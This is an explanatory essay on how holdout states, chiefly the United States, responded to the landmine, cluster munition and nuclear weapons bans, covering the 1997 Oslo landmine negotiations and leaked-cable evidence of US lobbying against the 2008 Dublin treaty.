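# How Great Powers Respond to Weapons Bans Negotiated Without Them

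## The weapons bans and the states that stayed outside

Since 1997, groups of mostly small and medium-sized states have led the negotiation of three treaties that ban antipersonnel landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons. The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel have joined none of them. They are holdout states, meaning states that have or rely on a banned weapon and refuse to join the ban. Supporters of the bans used breakaway processes, which are treaty negotiations that willing states hold outside the established forum so that opponents cannot veto the result.

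### The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and its consensus rule

The established forum for landmines and cluster munitions was the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which aims to ban or restrict weapons that cause needless suffering to combatants or strike civilians indiscriminately. States adopted it on 10 October 1980, and it entered into force in 1983, according to *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, an overview by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA).

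The convention's main text sets out how states join and how they can add new rules, while five separate protocols contain the prohibitions. These cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and the unexploded munitions that a war leaves behind. A state can belong to the convention without accepting every protocol. In July 2023 UNODA counted 126 parties to the convention, but only 106 to the amended protocol on mines and 97 to the one on explosive remnants.

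Any party may propose a new protocol, but the members decide by consensus, so a single participating state can block it by objecting. A government that dislikes a proposed ban can refuse the mandate, which opens negotiations and defines their purpose, or it can let the talks run and refuse the final text. It can also hold out for a vaguer mandate to avoid the embarrassment of an open refusal.

The consensus rule gives states with large arsenals a reason to take part, since no majority can overrule them, and they are more likely to observe limits they have accepted. The CCW has also produced prohibitions under this rule, including a 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons, adopted before anyone had used them. Its members have been discussing lethal autonomous weapons systems since 2017.

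The Conference on Disarmament, a separate negotiating body in Geneva with 61 members in 1997, also works by consensus. *Closing In On a Landmine Ban*, an article by the journalist Jim Wurst from that summer, describes its first step on landmines, which was to appoint a coordinator to consult on a possible mandate. Syria's delegate, who wanted talks on nuclear disarmament at the same time, had to leave the room so that the decision could pass.

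### How three groups of states got around the veto

The first break came over landmines. In May 1996 CCW members tightened the protocol on mines. They restricted mines that stay live indefinitely but barely restricted "smart" mines, which destroy or deactivate themselves after a set time. Wurst reported that only four states at the review conference backed language calling for a complete ban. That October the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, launched a separate negotiation in Ottawa. The Ottawa Process moved through Vienna and Bonn to Brussels, where 97 states, including thirteen of NATO's sixteen members, signed a declaration in June 1997 that committed them to a comprehensive ban by the end of the year. Negotiators settled the final text in Oslo in September.

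In the CCW talks in Geneva, a single opponent could stop a ban. At Oslo, any change to the draft needed a two-thirds majority, so a state that wanted an exception had to win that majority from a conference made up largely of governments already pledged to a comprehensive ban.

A ban on cluster munitions followed a decade later. A cluster munition is a container, dropped from an aircraft or fired from the ground, that scatters explosive submunitions over a wide area. Many of the submunitions fail to explode and remain dangerous for years. Israel used cluster munitions on a large scale in southern Lebanon in July and August 2006. That November, at the review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), 27 states proposed a mandate to negotiate on them. The United States, with British support, blocked the mandate, according to *Cluster munitions and the CCW*, a briefing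 by the British campaign group Article 36. On 17 November, Norway announced that it would hold its own conference.

This was the start of the Oslo Process of 2007–2008, which was separate from the landmine talks held in Oslo in September 1997. Borrie (2008), in *How the Cluster Munition Ban Was Won*, counted 46 states behind the founding declaration in February 2007, 68 at the next meeting in Lima and 138 in Vienna that December. In May 2008, 107 governments adopted the treaty in Dublin. Many of the newcomers were developing countries. Some had cluster munitions on their territory, and some had never belonged to the CCW. They cared more about the weapon's harm to civilians than about its military use, which had taken up most of the time in Geneva.

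The breakaway Oslo talks also prompted action in the CCW, the forum they had left. In June 2007 the United States announced that it now favoured negotiating on cluster munitions within the CCW, though it still opposed a ban. By November the members had agreed to "negotiate a proposal", which did not commit them to a binding treaty. Borrie doubted that they would have agreed even to that without the competition from Oslo. The CCW effort ended in 2011, when members failed to agree on a protocol.

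For nuclear weapons, the obstacle was a different set of institutions. The main treaty, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), includes five nuclear-armed states, and its members try to adopt the outcome of their periodic reviews by consensus. The latest review, in 2026, was the third in a row to end without consensus. In 2017, supporters of a ban instead used a UN conference in New York, where General Assembly rules allowed a vote, and 122 states voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW). As in Ottawa and Oslo, the states with the weapons could not block the text by objecting to it, although this time the supporters had stayed within the United Nations.

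| | Mine Ban Treaty | Convention on Cluster Munitions | Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiated | Ottawa Process, October 1996 to September 1997 | Oslo Process, February 2007 to May 2008 | UN conference in New York, March to July 2017 |
| Adopted | September 1997, Oslo | 30 May 2008, Dublin | July 2017, New York |
| In force | 1 March 1999 | 1 August 2010 | January 2021 |
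| Prohibits | Use, production, stockpiling and transfer of antipersonnel mines | Use, production, stockpiling and transfer of cluster munitions | Development, testing, production, possession, use and threat of use of nuclear weapons |
| Membership in 2026 | 162 parties | 112 parties, 12 further signatories | 75 parties, 26 further signatories |
| Main holdouts | United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan | United States, Russia, China, India, Israel, Pakistan | The nine nuclear-armed states and the allies that the United States protects with its nuclear weapons |

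Membership of the Mine Ban Treaty has changed since late 2025, when Landmine Monitor (2025), the campaigners' annual survey, counted 166 parties and 31 states outside. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania completed their withdrawal that December, and Finland and Poland were due to follow early in 2026. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, called this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. Lebanon joined in May 2026, becoming the 162nd party, according to Human Rights Watch's *Lebanon Joins Mine Ban Treaty* (2026). Ukraine remains a party but is trying to suspend its obligations during the war with Russia, a step Landmine Monitor considers unlawful under the treaty.

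Lithuania left the cluster munition ban in March 2025, the only state to withdraw so far, and Vanuatu joined a year later. The nuclear ban is still growing slowly. It had 75 parties and 26 signatories when its first review conference opened, according to allAfrica's *Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer* (2026). Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reported that the conference closed on 4 December 2026 with a political declaration and nine decisions, all adopted by consensus, though consensus comes more easily among states that already agree on the ban. The absentees included all nine nuclear-armed states, NATO countries, South Korea, Australia and Japan, according to Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026).

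### Why a holdout cares about a treaty it has not signed

A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, so a state that stays outside a weapons ban is legally free to ignore it. In practice, the first problems it faces tend to be with its allies.

A weapons ban can affect a country's military bases abroad even if that country never signed it. The draft landmine treaty of 1997 required each member to destroy the stockpiled mines it owned and any others under its "jurisdiction or control". It also prohibited transferring mines to anyone, directly or indirectly. When a country hosting American forces joins such a treaty, its lawyers have to decide whether an American stockpile on its territory is under its control, and whether letting munitions pass through its ports counts as a transfer. If they answer yes, the United States has to move the weapons.

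Joint operations raise a similar problem. Both conventional weapons bans forbid members to assist, encourage or induce anyone to do what the treaty prohibits. A member could be giving unlawful assistance if its tanker aircraft refuels an American bomber loaded with cluster munitions, or if one of its officers helps choose the bomber's targets. During the cluster munition talks, the United States pressed its allies on both bases and joint operations. The allies were also worried, since many expected that domestic politics would make the treaty hard to refuse. Interoperability, the ability of armed forces from different states to operate together, was almost the last question the Dublin negotiators settled, in Article 21.

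A ban that many states have joined also creates stigma, which harms the reputation of those who use, make or defend the weapon. Stigma is harder to measure than a base closure, but some of its effects are visible in investment and votes. Twelve members of the cluster munition ban have passed laws against investing in the weapon, according to a Convention on Cluster Munitions (2026) fact sheet, so a manufacturer in a holdout state can lose foreign investors. In December 2025, 131 states voted for the annual UN resolution supporting the treaty, 41 abstained and two voted against. Twenty states outside the treaty have voted for the resolution every year since 2021. Few holdouts seem to want to defend the weapon on the record, although the resolution still receives fewer votes in favour than it did from 2021 to 2023.

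Holdout governments also face pressure from their own citizens and legislators, who have something definite to demand when a treaty has a signing date. In June 1997, 164 members of the US House of Representatives wrote to President Bill Clinton asking for American support for the Ottawa Process. In the Senate, 57 senators cosponsored a bill to stop new American deployments of antipersonnel mines starting in 2000. Norman Schwarzkopf, who had commanded the coalition forces in the 1991 Gulf War, supported a ban. Wurst judged the Defense Department to be the one major obstacle.

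In the longer term, states outside a ban may worry that it will become customary international law, which binds states without a treaty. A customary rule forms when states follow a practice widely and consistently because they believe the law requires it. Such a rule could bind countries that never signed the ban, except those that had objected persistently since before the rule took shape. This exception gives holdouts a legal reason to keep repeating their opposition, even when nobody expects it to change the treaty.

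Article 36 suspected that the United States had another motive for seeking a CCW protocol on cluster munitions. In the group's view, Washington objected to the Oslo Process because the process had bypassed the proper channels, and the dispute was partly about who makes the rules in international affairs. Article 36 was campaigning against the protocol when it wrote this, so it was not a neutral source. Still, the motive is plausible for a state whose influence depends partly on its veto in the older forums.

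### The responses open to a holdout

A government that does not want to accept a ban has roughly six options:

- It can join the negotiations late and ask for exceptions that would let it keep the weapons it values most.
- It can lobby its allies inside the talks to weaken the draft or to stay out of the treaty.
- It can seek a clause on joint operations, so that allies who join the ban can still fight alongside it.
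- It can propose a rival instrument, a weaker agreement in a forum where it has a veto.
- It can announce a national policy that limits its own use of the weapon and that it remains free to change.
- It can stay away and denounce the treaty as ineffective or dangerous.

States can combine these responses. In 2007 the United States stayed out of the Oslo Process, pressured its allies who were taking part, and backed the competing CCW talks.

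### Does a ban without the main producers achieve anything?

The holdouts' main argument is that a ban without the principal users and producers removes few weapons. Ralph Earle, deputy director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, made this case to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva on 31 July 1997. He pointed out that more than half the conference's members had not endorsed the Brussels declaration, and that those states accounted for half or more of the world's population, economic output and past landmine activity. He argued that negotiating in Geneva would take longer but would produce a treaty that covered the major producers and exporters, who were more likely to accept a ban they had helped to write. Sergey Lavrov, then Russia's ambassador to the UN, had already told the General Assembly that a landmine treaty would be "senseless" without the full participation of major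 producers.

Part of the reply was that the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva offered no real alternative. It had not agreed on an agenda for 1997. Some members opposed any landmine ban, others wanted nuclear disarmament first, and either group could block the rest. The conference never negotiated a ban. Many of the countries where the mines lay were not members, so it could claim to represent the states that mattered only by counting producers and leaving out most of the victims.

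Wurst hoped that holdouts from the Mine Ban Treaty might eventually join it, as China and France joined the NPT nearly 25 years after it opened for signature. The Mine Ban Treaty has now been open for 29 years, and the United States, Russia and China have not joined. Wurst also noted that members give up importing and exporting mines as well as using them, which shrinks the market for producers outside the treaty.

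The strength of the holdouts' argument depends on the weapon. Forty-one members of the cluster munition ban declared stockpiles, and by 2026 they had destroyed all of them, some 1.5 million munitions containing 178.5 million submunitions. That is a large reduction, though it came from the governments most willing to give up the weapons. The nuclear ban has no comparable figure. None of the nine nuclear-armed states belongs to it, and more than 12,000 warheads remain, so the case for that treaty has to rest on stigma and future law.

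The recent withdrawals from the Mine Ban Treaty support the argument in a different way. All five departing countries cited security, specifically Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Russia never joined the treaty and has used antipersonnel mines extensively in the war. At the signing conference in 1997, Armenia said that it supported the treaty but would join only if its neighbours made a similar commitment, and UNODA (2025) still lists this as its position. A powerful holdout can keep a nervous neighbour from joining, and the five withdrawals suggest that it can also lead countries that had already given up the weapon to leave.

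## The United States at the 1997 landmine negotiations

The United States was the only large military power outside the Mine Ban Treaty that took a full part in negotiating its final text. It came to Oslo in September 1997 with a list of changes, failed to win the ones it cared about most, and withdrew on 17 September, a day before the conference formally adopted the treaty. President Bill Clinton had called for the elimination of antipersonnel mines in 1994, so the dispute was over the forum, the dates and the exceptions.

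### The 1996 protocol and the turn to Geneva

The mines protocol that CCW members agreed on in May 1996 had a loophole, because it defined an antipersonnel mine as one "primarily designed" to explode when a person comes near or touches it. A government could keep such a mine by claiming that it had another main purpose. The protocol also let states delay some of its restrictions for up to nine years. According to a United Nations record of the closing session, the American delegation called that delay excessive and regretted that the protocol set up no way to investigate violations. Sixteen months later, at the landmine negotiations, the United States also asked for a nine-year delay.

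Clinton set out American policy on 16 May 1996, two weeks after the CCW talks closed. The United States would seek a worldwide ban, but it would keep using self-destructing "smart" mines anywhere until an international ban took effect. In Korea, it would keep using mines of every type until the threat ended or alternatives existed.

In January 1997 the administration decided to pursue that ban only in the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, whose members included Russia and China. According to Human Rights Watch's *World Report 1998*, the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL), a coalition of more than 1,000 organisations, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) condemned the move as a diversion. The Geneva conference made little progress. On 14 August its coordinator on landmines, the Australian ambassador John Campbell, said the conference would not take up the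 subject until the outcome of the Ottawa Process was clear.

Supporters of the ban may have welcomed the deadlock in Geneva. *Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process* (Velin, 1997), an account of the Oslo conference, reports that Canada spoke in favour of taking up mines in Geneva but never proposed a date, and that sources close to its government said it wanted no agreement there until the Ottawa text was finished. The Geneva session ended on 9 September, during the Oslo talks, without even a timetable for discussing mines.

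### The announcement of 18 August

By August the White House faced vigils outside its gates and a petition with more than 100,000 signatures. On 18 August it announced that the United States would join the Oslo negotiations, hoping to sign a treaty in December. In the full statement, printed in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Decision to Join Ottawa Process on Landmines* (1997), it also promised to continue "step-by-step negotiations toward a global ban" in Geneva. An American delegate told the Conference on Disarmament the same thing three days later.

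According to Leklem's *U.S. To Join 'Ottawa Process'; Will Seek Changes to Treaty*, American officials presented their position to about 40 of the participating countries before the talks opened, and the State Department described the tone as positive. Campaigners, however, feared that an exception for the United States would encourage other governments to ask for their own.

### What the United States asked for

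**Korea.** On 1 September, the opening day of the Oslo negotiations, the American delegation proposed an exception for activities in support of a United Nations command that had concluded an armistice, if carried out by a treaty member taking part in that command. *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* (Maslen and Herby, 1998), written by two members of the ICRC delegation at Oslo, gives the wording. The operative phrase did not name Korea, but it fitted the command that an American general led there under the 1953 armistice.

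Some American anti-tank weapons, known as mixed systems, scatter anti-tank and antipersonnel mines together. The antipersonnel mines stop enemy soldiers from clearing the anti-tank mines on foot. The draft treaty banned every antipersonnel mine but allowed anti-tank mines with "anti-handling devices", which explode when someone tampers with the mine. The United States first asked for an exception for mixed systems. It also tried to widen the definition of an anti-handling device, which had to be part of the anti-tank mine, linked or attached to it, or placed under it. The American amendment added "or near", so that an antipersonnel mine lying close to an anti-tank mine would count as a legal device. One negotiator told Velin that this was like "painting the word 'dog' on the side of a cow". According to the Arms Control Association's *The Ottawa Landmine Treaty*, the amendment would have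 exempted three American systems from the ban.

The Pentagon also worried that the draft's definition, which had dropped the word "primarily", would cover too many weapons. According to Wurst, defence officials said in July that a similar definition without the word would cover 35 weapon systems, many of them unrelated to landmines.

The administration initially wanted either to keep the treaty from entering into force until a majority of mine producers and users had ratified it, or to let a state defer parts of it for nine years. Cloud, in *Clinton Spurns Global Ban On Land Mines*, reported that critics reached their figure of 19 years by adding nine years of deferral after ratification to the ten-year phase-out already in the treaty. The ten years applied only to clearing mines already in the ground. Stockpiles had to be destroyed within four years, and the ban on use had no phase-out.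 By the same arithmetic, a state that took the full deferral could have laid new mines for nine years, kept stockpiles for 13 and left old minefields in place for 19.

American officials told Reuters that the nine-year deferral would run from signature, according to The Independent's *US offers compromise on global landmine ban* (1997). If so, it would have ended in December 2006, however late a country ratified.

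The United States wanted the right to leave the treaty if it was attacked. The draft required a year's notice, and a state at war when the year ended would have stayed bound until the war was over. This right to withdraw had little value to a government that wanted mines in case of a North Korean invasion.

On verification, the United States wanted a stricter treaty, with more exchange of information and stronger fact-finding missions. Australia was one of the few countries likely to support the United States, because most delegations thought an intrusive inspection system would cost too much.

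The United States also sought two smaller changes to the treaty, without success. It proposed exempting members from having to destroy another country's mines on their territory, which would have protected American stockpiles in allied countries. It also joined Britain in opposing a passage in the preamble that implied antipersonnel mines cannot, in principle, distinguish civilians from soldiers.

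Contemporary accounts disagree on how many demands the United States made. Holly Burkhalter, who coordinated the US Campaign to Ban Landmines, counted five in a briefing for the Institute for Policy Studies. Her list left out verification and included a right to sign with reservations, which are declarations that exempt a state from part of a treaty. Clinton spoke of two. The counts differ partly because the package shrank as the conference went on.

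### How the package changed

Until the second weekend of the talks, the United States had said it could not sign any treaty that limited its use of mines in Korea. That weekend, it told its allies that it would drop its demand for a permanent exception there and accept the ban, provided that countries could choose to defer it for nine years. Officials pointed out that the 1996 protocol allowed the same period, but did not mention that their own delegation had called it excessive.

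The offer still protected mixed mines, with no end date. On 16 September the Americans asked for a 24-hour suspension to look for support, and the conference agreed. In these last days the Canadian prime minister, Jean Chrétien, telephoned Clinton late at night to discuss dropping every demand except a long deferral. The ICBL and the governments most committed to the ban denounced the idea when they heard of it.

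The delay produced no new votes. The head of the American delegation, Eric Newsom, told the conference he had found no support for keeping mines in Korea for nine years or for exempting certain types of mine, RFE/RL reported. The delegates agreed on the text at noon on 17 September.

Clinton explained the decision in Washington that day. He said two requirements remained, "an adequate transition period" and the preservation of American anti-tank mines (White House, *Remarks by the President on Land Mines*, 1997). He said the Joint Chiefs of Staff had changed their position three times to bring the two sides closer. He also announced that the United States would stop using antipersonnel mines outside Korea by 2003, have alternatives ready for Korea by 2006, and return to Geneva to seek a ban on exports.

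Close observers told Velin, however, that the American position had barely changed in a year and a half. They had a point about the mixed mines, which the United States never offered to give up. But its position on Korea did change, from a permanent exception to a temporary one.

### Why the conference refused

When consensus proved impossible, a state that wanted to change the draft needed a two-thirds majority. Norway took this rule from the conference that negotiated the 1977 protocols to the Geneva Conventions. Only states that had formally supported the Brussels declaration of June could vote. The conference adopted these rules by consensus on the first day, without objection from the United States.

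Ninety states came as full participants. If all of them had voted, an amendment would have needed 60 votes to reach the required two-thirds, and 31 could have defeated it. About a third of the participants were African states, including heavily mined countries such as Angola and Mozambique, and they stayed united in opposing exceptions to the ban. In Velin's judgment, this group was large enough to block any concession to the United States.

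The delegations never voted. The chairman, South African ambassador Jacob Selebi, and the colleagues he had asked to lead smaller groups judged where the majority lay. This spared delegations from voting openly against the United States and denied the Americans a count that might have shown who was wavering. Human Rights Watch wrote that the United States withdrew its amendments because it expected to lose a formal vote. Selebi dismissed the press attention to the American demands, telling reporters that "the world is bigger than that."

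Before the conference, the ICBL's coordinator, Jody Williams, said in Brussels that the campaign wanted a treaty without exceptions, reservations or loopholes, and that no government should receive concessions that undermined it. As an official observer, the campaign could attend all the deliberations and speak. At least four national delegations also included a representative of a non-governmental organisation. Public attention was unusually high because Diana, Princess of Wales, who had campaigned against mines, had died the day before the conference opened.

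Other governments wanted exceptions too, which made the American requests harder to grant. Venezuela, for example, wanted to keep the right to use mines when its security and territory were under serious threat. Almost any government could claim such a threat at some point, and refusing Venezuela would have been awkward after granting the United States an exception for Korea.

Australia, Germany and Spain were willing to support parts of the U.S. package, and Japan also wanted a grace period. But delegates said privately that no concession to Washington would bring in China or Russia, so weakening the text would have gained only the U.S. signature.

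### What the treaty says instead

| Subject | American request | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Korea | Permanent exception, later a nine-year deferral | No exception for any place |
| Mixed mines | Protect antipersonnel mines "near" an anti-tank mine | Device must be part of the anti-tank mine, linked or attached to it, or under it |
| Delay | Up to nine years | No general deferral; four years to destroy stockpiles, ten to clear mined areas, with extensions possible for clearance |
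| Reservations | Allowed, on Burkhalter's list | None allowed |
| Withdrawal | Available to a state under attack | Six months' notice, with no effect until any armed conflict the state is in has ended |
| Verification | More information exchange and fact-finding | Annual reports, and fact-finding missions if a majority of members voting agrees |

The first Austrian draft banned reservations, and the ban survived unchanged, although several states tried to delete it or add an exception for wartime. Negotiators took longer to agree on withdrawal. Some governments wanted no right to leave at all, because a country would be most tempted to use it during a war. The final clause made leaving in peacetime easier by halving the draft's notice period. It kept the rule that a country in an armed conflict when its notice expired would stay bound until the conflict ended, so a country invaded a month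 after giving notice would have to fight the whole war without mines.

The text moved towards the American position only on verification, an issue Germany had pressed much longer and harder. Members can send a fact-finding mission to a country whose compliance is in doubt, at 72 hours' notice and for up to 14 days.

The treaty has no clause on joint operations that limits its ban on assistance. When Canada ratified the treaty, it attached its own interpretation that its soldiers would not be giving unlawful assistance merely by serving in a UN operation in which a country outside the treaty used mines.

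### The military case for Korea

In a 1997 fact sheet, *U.S. Requirements for Landmines in Korea*, the White House argued that minefields would slow a North Korean invasion until aircraft and reinforcements arrived. Seoul, a city of more than 10 million people, lies 27 miles from the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas. Nearly a million North Korean troops stood on the other side, facing 37,000 Americans and the South Korean army. The White House added that fences and signs marked the existing minefields, that South Korean soldiers watched them, and that any unmarked American mines laid during a war would destroy themselves within 15 days.

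Computerised war games predicted that as many as 6,000 more American and South Korean soldiers would die without antipersonnel mines, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *World Corners US on Land Mine Pact*. Carl Conetta, an analyst at the Project on Defense Alternatives, objected that the figure was calculated as if nothing would replace the mines. James Hollingsworth, a retired general, had commanded 13 American and South Korean divisions in the 1970s and designed the strategy for defending Seoul. He thought the mines were "more or less a nuisance" that artillery and explosives could easily clear.

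The archival evidence came from *In Its Own Words*, a report that Human Rights Watch wrote with the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation and published in July 1997. Human Rights Watch had obtained a series of US Army studies from 1972 on mine warfare in Korea and Vietnam. Both organisations were campaigning for the ban.

Korean War records describe problems with the American use of mines. Around New Year's Day 1951, Chinese forces broke through American minefields by sending men ahead to set off the mines, and UN troops abandoned Seoul. China had apparently brought no mines into the war, but by spring it was using large numbers, most of them captured or improvised. One engineer officer wrote that of 120,000 mines shipped to Eighth Army units, only 20,000 were on record or in stock. American troops later walked into mines their own side had laid. In one incident, these mines killed or wounded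 16 men within minutes.

This is good evidence against the idea that minefields reliably hold back a mass infantry attack, but weaker evidence against the narrower claim that they buy time. A defence official conceded that landmines "don't stop troops; all they do is slow them down", as the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Prevails on Land Mines but Takes Heavy Fire* reported. The Army analyst who compiled the Korean study thought that casualty counts understated the effect of mines because they left out delayed operations and disrupted plans. Seoul is 27 miles from the border, so even a few hours' delay could matter.

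The casualty figures from Korea are also less damning than the anecdotes. Mines accounted for 305 of the 18,498 Americans killed in action, or 1.6 percent, and 2,401 of the 72,343 wounded. Human Rights Watch concluded that American defensive minefields caused more of these casualties than enemy mines did during advances. But the analyst wrote that mine casualties were highest along defensive lines, which does not establish who laid the mines. In Vietnam, by contrast, mines and booby traps caused a third of American casualties, and 90 percent of the components in these devices came from the United States. But that was largely a guerrilla war, with no fixed front like the one in Korea.

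Human Rights Watch acknowledged that a future Korean war would not repeat the last one. The minefields of 1951 were often unrecorded, while American commanders said they had mapped those of 1997. Neither side proved its case, because the war-game estimate depended on an assumption that the Pentagon had an interest in making, and the historical evidence came from minefields that the Army itself considered badly managed. Korea could also justify only part of the American package. The mixed mines were for use anywhere, and Clinton defended them by citing the border between Iraq and Kuwait as well as the outskirts of Seoul.

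### Could an earlier or smaller request have succeeded?

Some participants considered a smaller concession. Maslen and Herby wrote that the conference discussed a general transition period, which would have let any state defer the treaty for a set time. Negotiators had talked about two years. The conference dropped the idea when the United States said the proposed provision would not be enough for it to join early. That suggests a short deferral was at least negotiable, although the opposition to Chrétien's proposal shows how hard it would have been to win agreement to nine years. Japan's request for a grace period also failed.

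Deferral alone would not have led the United States to join the treaty. Clinton said that he could never agree to give up the anti-tank weapons, so an agreement would have required either permanently exempting systems that combined anti-tank and antipersonnel mines or removing the antipersonnel mines from them. Michael Leveck of the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation believed the administration knew that it had never brought an acceptable proposal to Oslo. Some officials in the State Department and the White House had argued that the humanitarian harm should take priority, but the Pentagon's view prevailed.

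Joining the negotiations earlier might have helped the United States more with the definitions. Maslen and Herby recalled that when governments met in Vienna in February 1997, opinion was about evenly divided on whether to keep the ambiguous definition that included "primarily". The United States attended only as an observer and was putting its effort into the Geneva talks. Austria removed the word from its next draft in March, and support for the clearer definition grew over the following months. An active American delegation in Vienna could have argued for the old wording while many governments were still undecided. By September, the United States needed the support of two-thirds of the conference to reopen the question.

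There is much less reason to think timing would have saved the Korea exception. The countries leading the process wanted a ban that applied everywhere, and the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, said afterwards that they "were not prepared to pay any price" for American participation. The Mail & Guardian quoted a British diplomat who called the outcome "very disappointing" and said the treaty would have been stronger with the United States in it.

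## American lobbying against the cluster munition ban, 2007–2008

The United States argued for its position at the landmine talks of September 1997 and lost. Ten years later it did not take part in the Oslo Process on cluster munitions, even as an observer, according to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *United States Cluster Munition Ban Policy*. The United States asked participating allies to change the draft before the text was final, and afterwards asked them to interpret the treaty in a way that limited its restrictions on American forces.

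At least one ally thought the United States should have attended the first Oslo conference. In January 2007, shortly before the conference, the American embassy in Rome delivered a démarche, a formal diplomatic approach, to Emanuele Farruggia of the Italian foreign ministry. Farruggia said that Italy would go mainly to listen, but would also attempt some "damage control" and try to steer the subject back into the CCW. He advised the Americans to go too if Norway invited them, because they could better influence the discussion by attending (US Embassy Rome, *Italy to Push for CCW Agreement on Cluster Munitions*, cable 07ROME194, 2007).

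### The leaked cables

Most of the evidence for what Washington did next comes from State Department cables that WikiLeaks made public. The Guardian published one on 1 December 2010, according to the Cluster Munition Coalition's *CMC responds to leaked cable on US-UK cluster bomb policy talks* (2010), and WikiLeaks released an important one on Afghanistan the next day. Many more followed in late August and early September 2011. By July 2012, Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor had counted 428 cables relating to cluster munitions, sent from 100 locations between 2003 and 2010.

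Instructions to embassies are good evidence of what Washington wanted its diplomats to say, but weaker evidence of what they said, since an ambassador can soften a message or add to it. An embassy's report gives one side's account of a conversation, and its writer has an interest in appearing persuasive. Telephone calls and talks between military officers may have left no cable. Even a complete record could not prove that a foreign government changed its position because of American lobbying rather than for its own reasons.

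### Pressing the allies before Dublin

In the spring of 2008 American diplomats concentrated on two paragraphs in the first article of the draft treaty. Paragraph (b) banned production, stockpiling and transfer, and paragraph (c) banned assistance. They wanted both deleted or substantially revised. Deleting (c) would have removed the main legal risk for allies in joint operations, but deleting (b) as well would have removed a large part of the ban itself.

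The Americans relied on allies inside the Oslo Process, known as the "like-minded" states, who also wanted the treaty to protect joint operations. Germany belonged to this group, but the others found its proposed wording inadequate. On 25 April the American embassy in Berlin asked the Australian embassy there for help pressing the Germans. Ada Cheung, an Australian foreign ministry official, told the Americans that her government shared their frustration but had wanted to see the exact points before responding, according to cable 08CANBERRA439, US Embassy Canberra's *Australia Responds to German Obstinacy on Cluster Munitions Negotiations* (2008). Cheung also said that the Germans and the new British representative had a shouting match over the German wording at a lunch during the CCW talks.

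The US embassy in Berlin also tried to recruit Canada, Britain, France and Japan for a joint démarche, but several of the governments it approached decided against one, according to its cable *Germany Discusses Position(s) on Cluster Munitions* (08BERLIN605, 2008). When the Americans complained that Germany was inflexible in the CCW, Heinrich Haupt of the German foreign ministry asked how they could criticise Germany while Washington had "no expressed position". He added that pressure from the German parliament had risen "200 per cent" in two months, and hinted that some of Germany's conditions for supporting the Oslo treaty were no longer firm. On 9 May a more senior colleague, Ruediger Luedeking, said he saw no reason to delete paragraph (b), though he agreed that (c) raised significant problems for joint operations.

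NATO's ambassadors discussed the proposed ban in Brussels on 13 May, six days before the Dublin conference opened. The chairman of the alliance's Military Committee warned that a ban could affect operational planning, the raising of forces, and agreements on bases and transit. The Norwegian ambassador objected that this advice assumed a total ban, when the stated goal was to ban munitions that caused unacceptable harm to civilians. The American ambassador, Victoria Nuland, replied that the United States expected allies not to commit themselves to anything NATO's military authorities judged harmful to its operations. She then pressed for the disputed paragraphs to be deleted or substantially revised, according to cable 08USNATO170, US Mission to NATO's *NATO Military Advice on Oslo Process and Cluster Munitions* (2008).

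Canada's ambassador said his country could not accept those paragraphs as drafted and would not sign anything that made its soldiers choose between prosecution and death on the battlefield. Spain and Portugal pointed out that the Oslo Process could approve the treaty by a two-thirds vote, so the like-minded states needed more supporters.

### Warships and disaster relief

On 21 May, the third day of the Dublin conference, Stephen Mull, the acting US assistant secretary of state for political-military affairs, told reporters that if the draft treaty passed unchanged, any American military ship would be "technically not able to get involved in a peacekeeping operation" or provide disaster relief. Gollust reported in *US Wary of Pending Treaty Banning Cluster Munitions* that Mull gave as examples the earthquake in China and the storm in Burma that month, and the Asian tsunami of 2004.

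Mull said that most American units had cluster munitions in their inventories, so a country that let an American ship into port, even to deliver food, might be breaking the treaty's ban on assistance. When a reporter asked why the navy could not simply take the munitions off its ships, Mull answered that defending the country came first, and that the United States would not "unilaterally get rid of" weapons its planners considered necessary. Foreign Policy In Focus' *A Cluster of Fallacies* reports the exchange.

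Human Rights Watch replied the next day that the Mine Ban Treaty contained virtually the same provision on assistance, and that its 156 members included most American allies. These allies had carried out joint operations with American forces without incurring liability, it said, and no country had ever turned away an American relief mission because of the weapons that might be on board. It added that Burma and China were not taking part in the talks, so the new treaty would not have bound them.

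This is a convincing answer on relief work. The comparison is not exact, since a ship carrying no landmines would never have tested the earlier treaty, but Mull offered no case in which a port had closed. The landmine precedent did, however, support the American concern about weapons depots. That November, the US State Department recalled in cable 08STATE125632, *Demarche to Italy, Spain, and Qatar Regarding Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008), that the United States had to remove all its antipersonnel mines from Italy and Spain after the landmine treaty. Washington therefore had good reason to fear for its stockpiles, and Mull seems to have talked about earthquakes because they were the more appealing example.

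### The instructions of November and December 2008

The Dublin conference kept both paragraphs but added Article 21, which allows members to take part in military operations with states outside the treaty. The United States then sought a generous reading of the new article. A week before the treaty opened for signature in Oslo on 3 December, the State Department sent a general démarche, STATE 125512, for NATO allies and coalition partners. The démarche's number comes from the department's *Retransmittal* (2008), a later copy sent to three Pacific posts as cable 08STATE127398.

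On 1 December the US State Department sent the embassy in Zagreb a fuller, confidential version, cable 08STATE126440, *Demarche to NATO and Coalition Partners on Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008). In it the department feared that the convention could limit American forces' ability to store cluster munitions in member states, move through their territory, and fight alongside their armies. It told embassies to find out whether their hosts would sign, explain why the United States would not, and say that it expected Article 21 to let combined operations continue. It also told them to ask governments to consult Washington before doing anything that would "jeopardize military cooperation".

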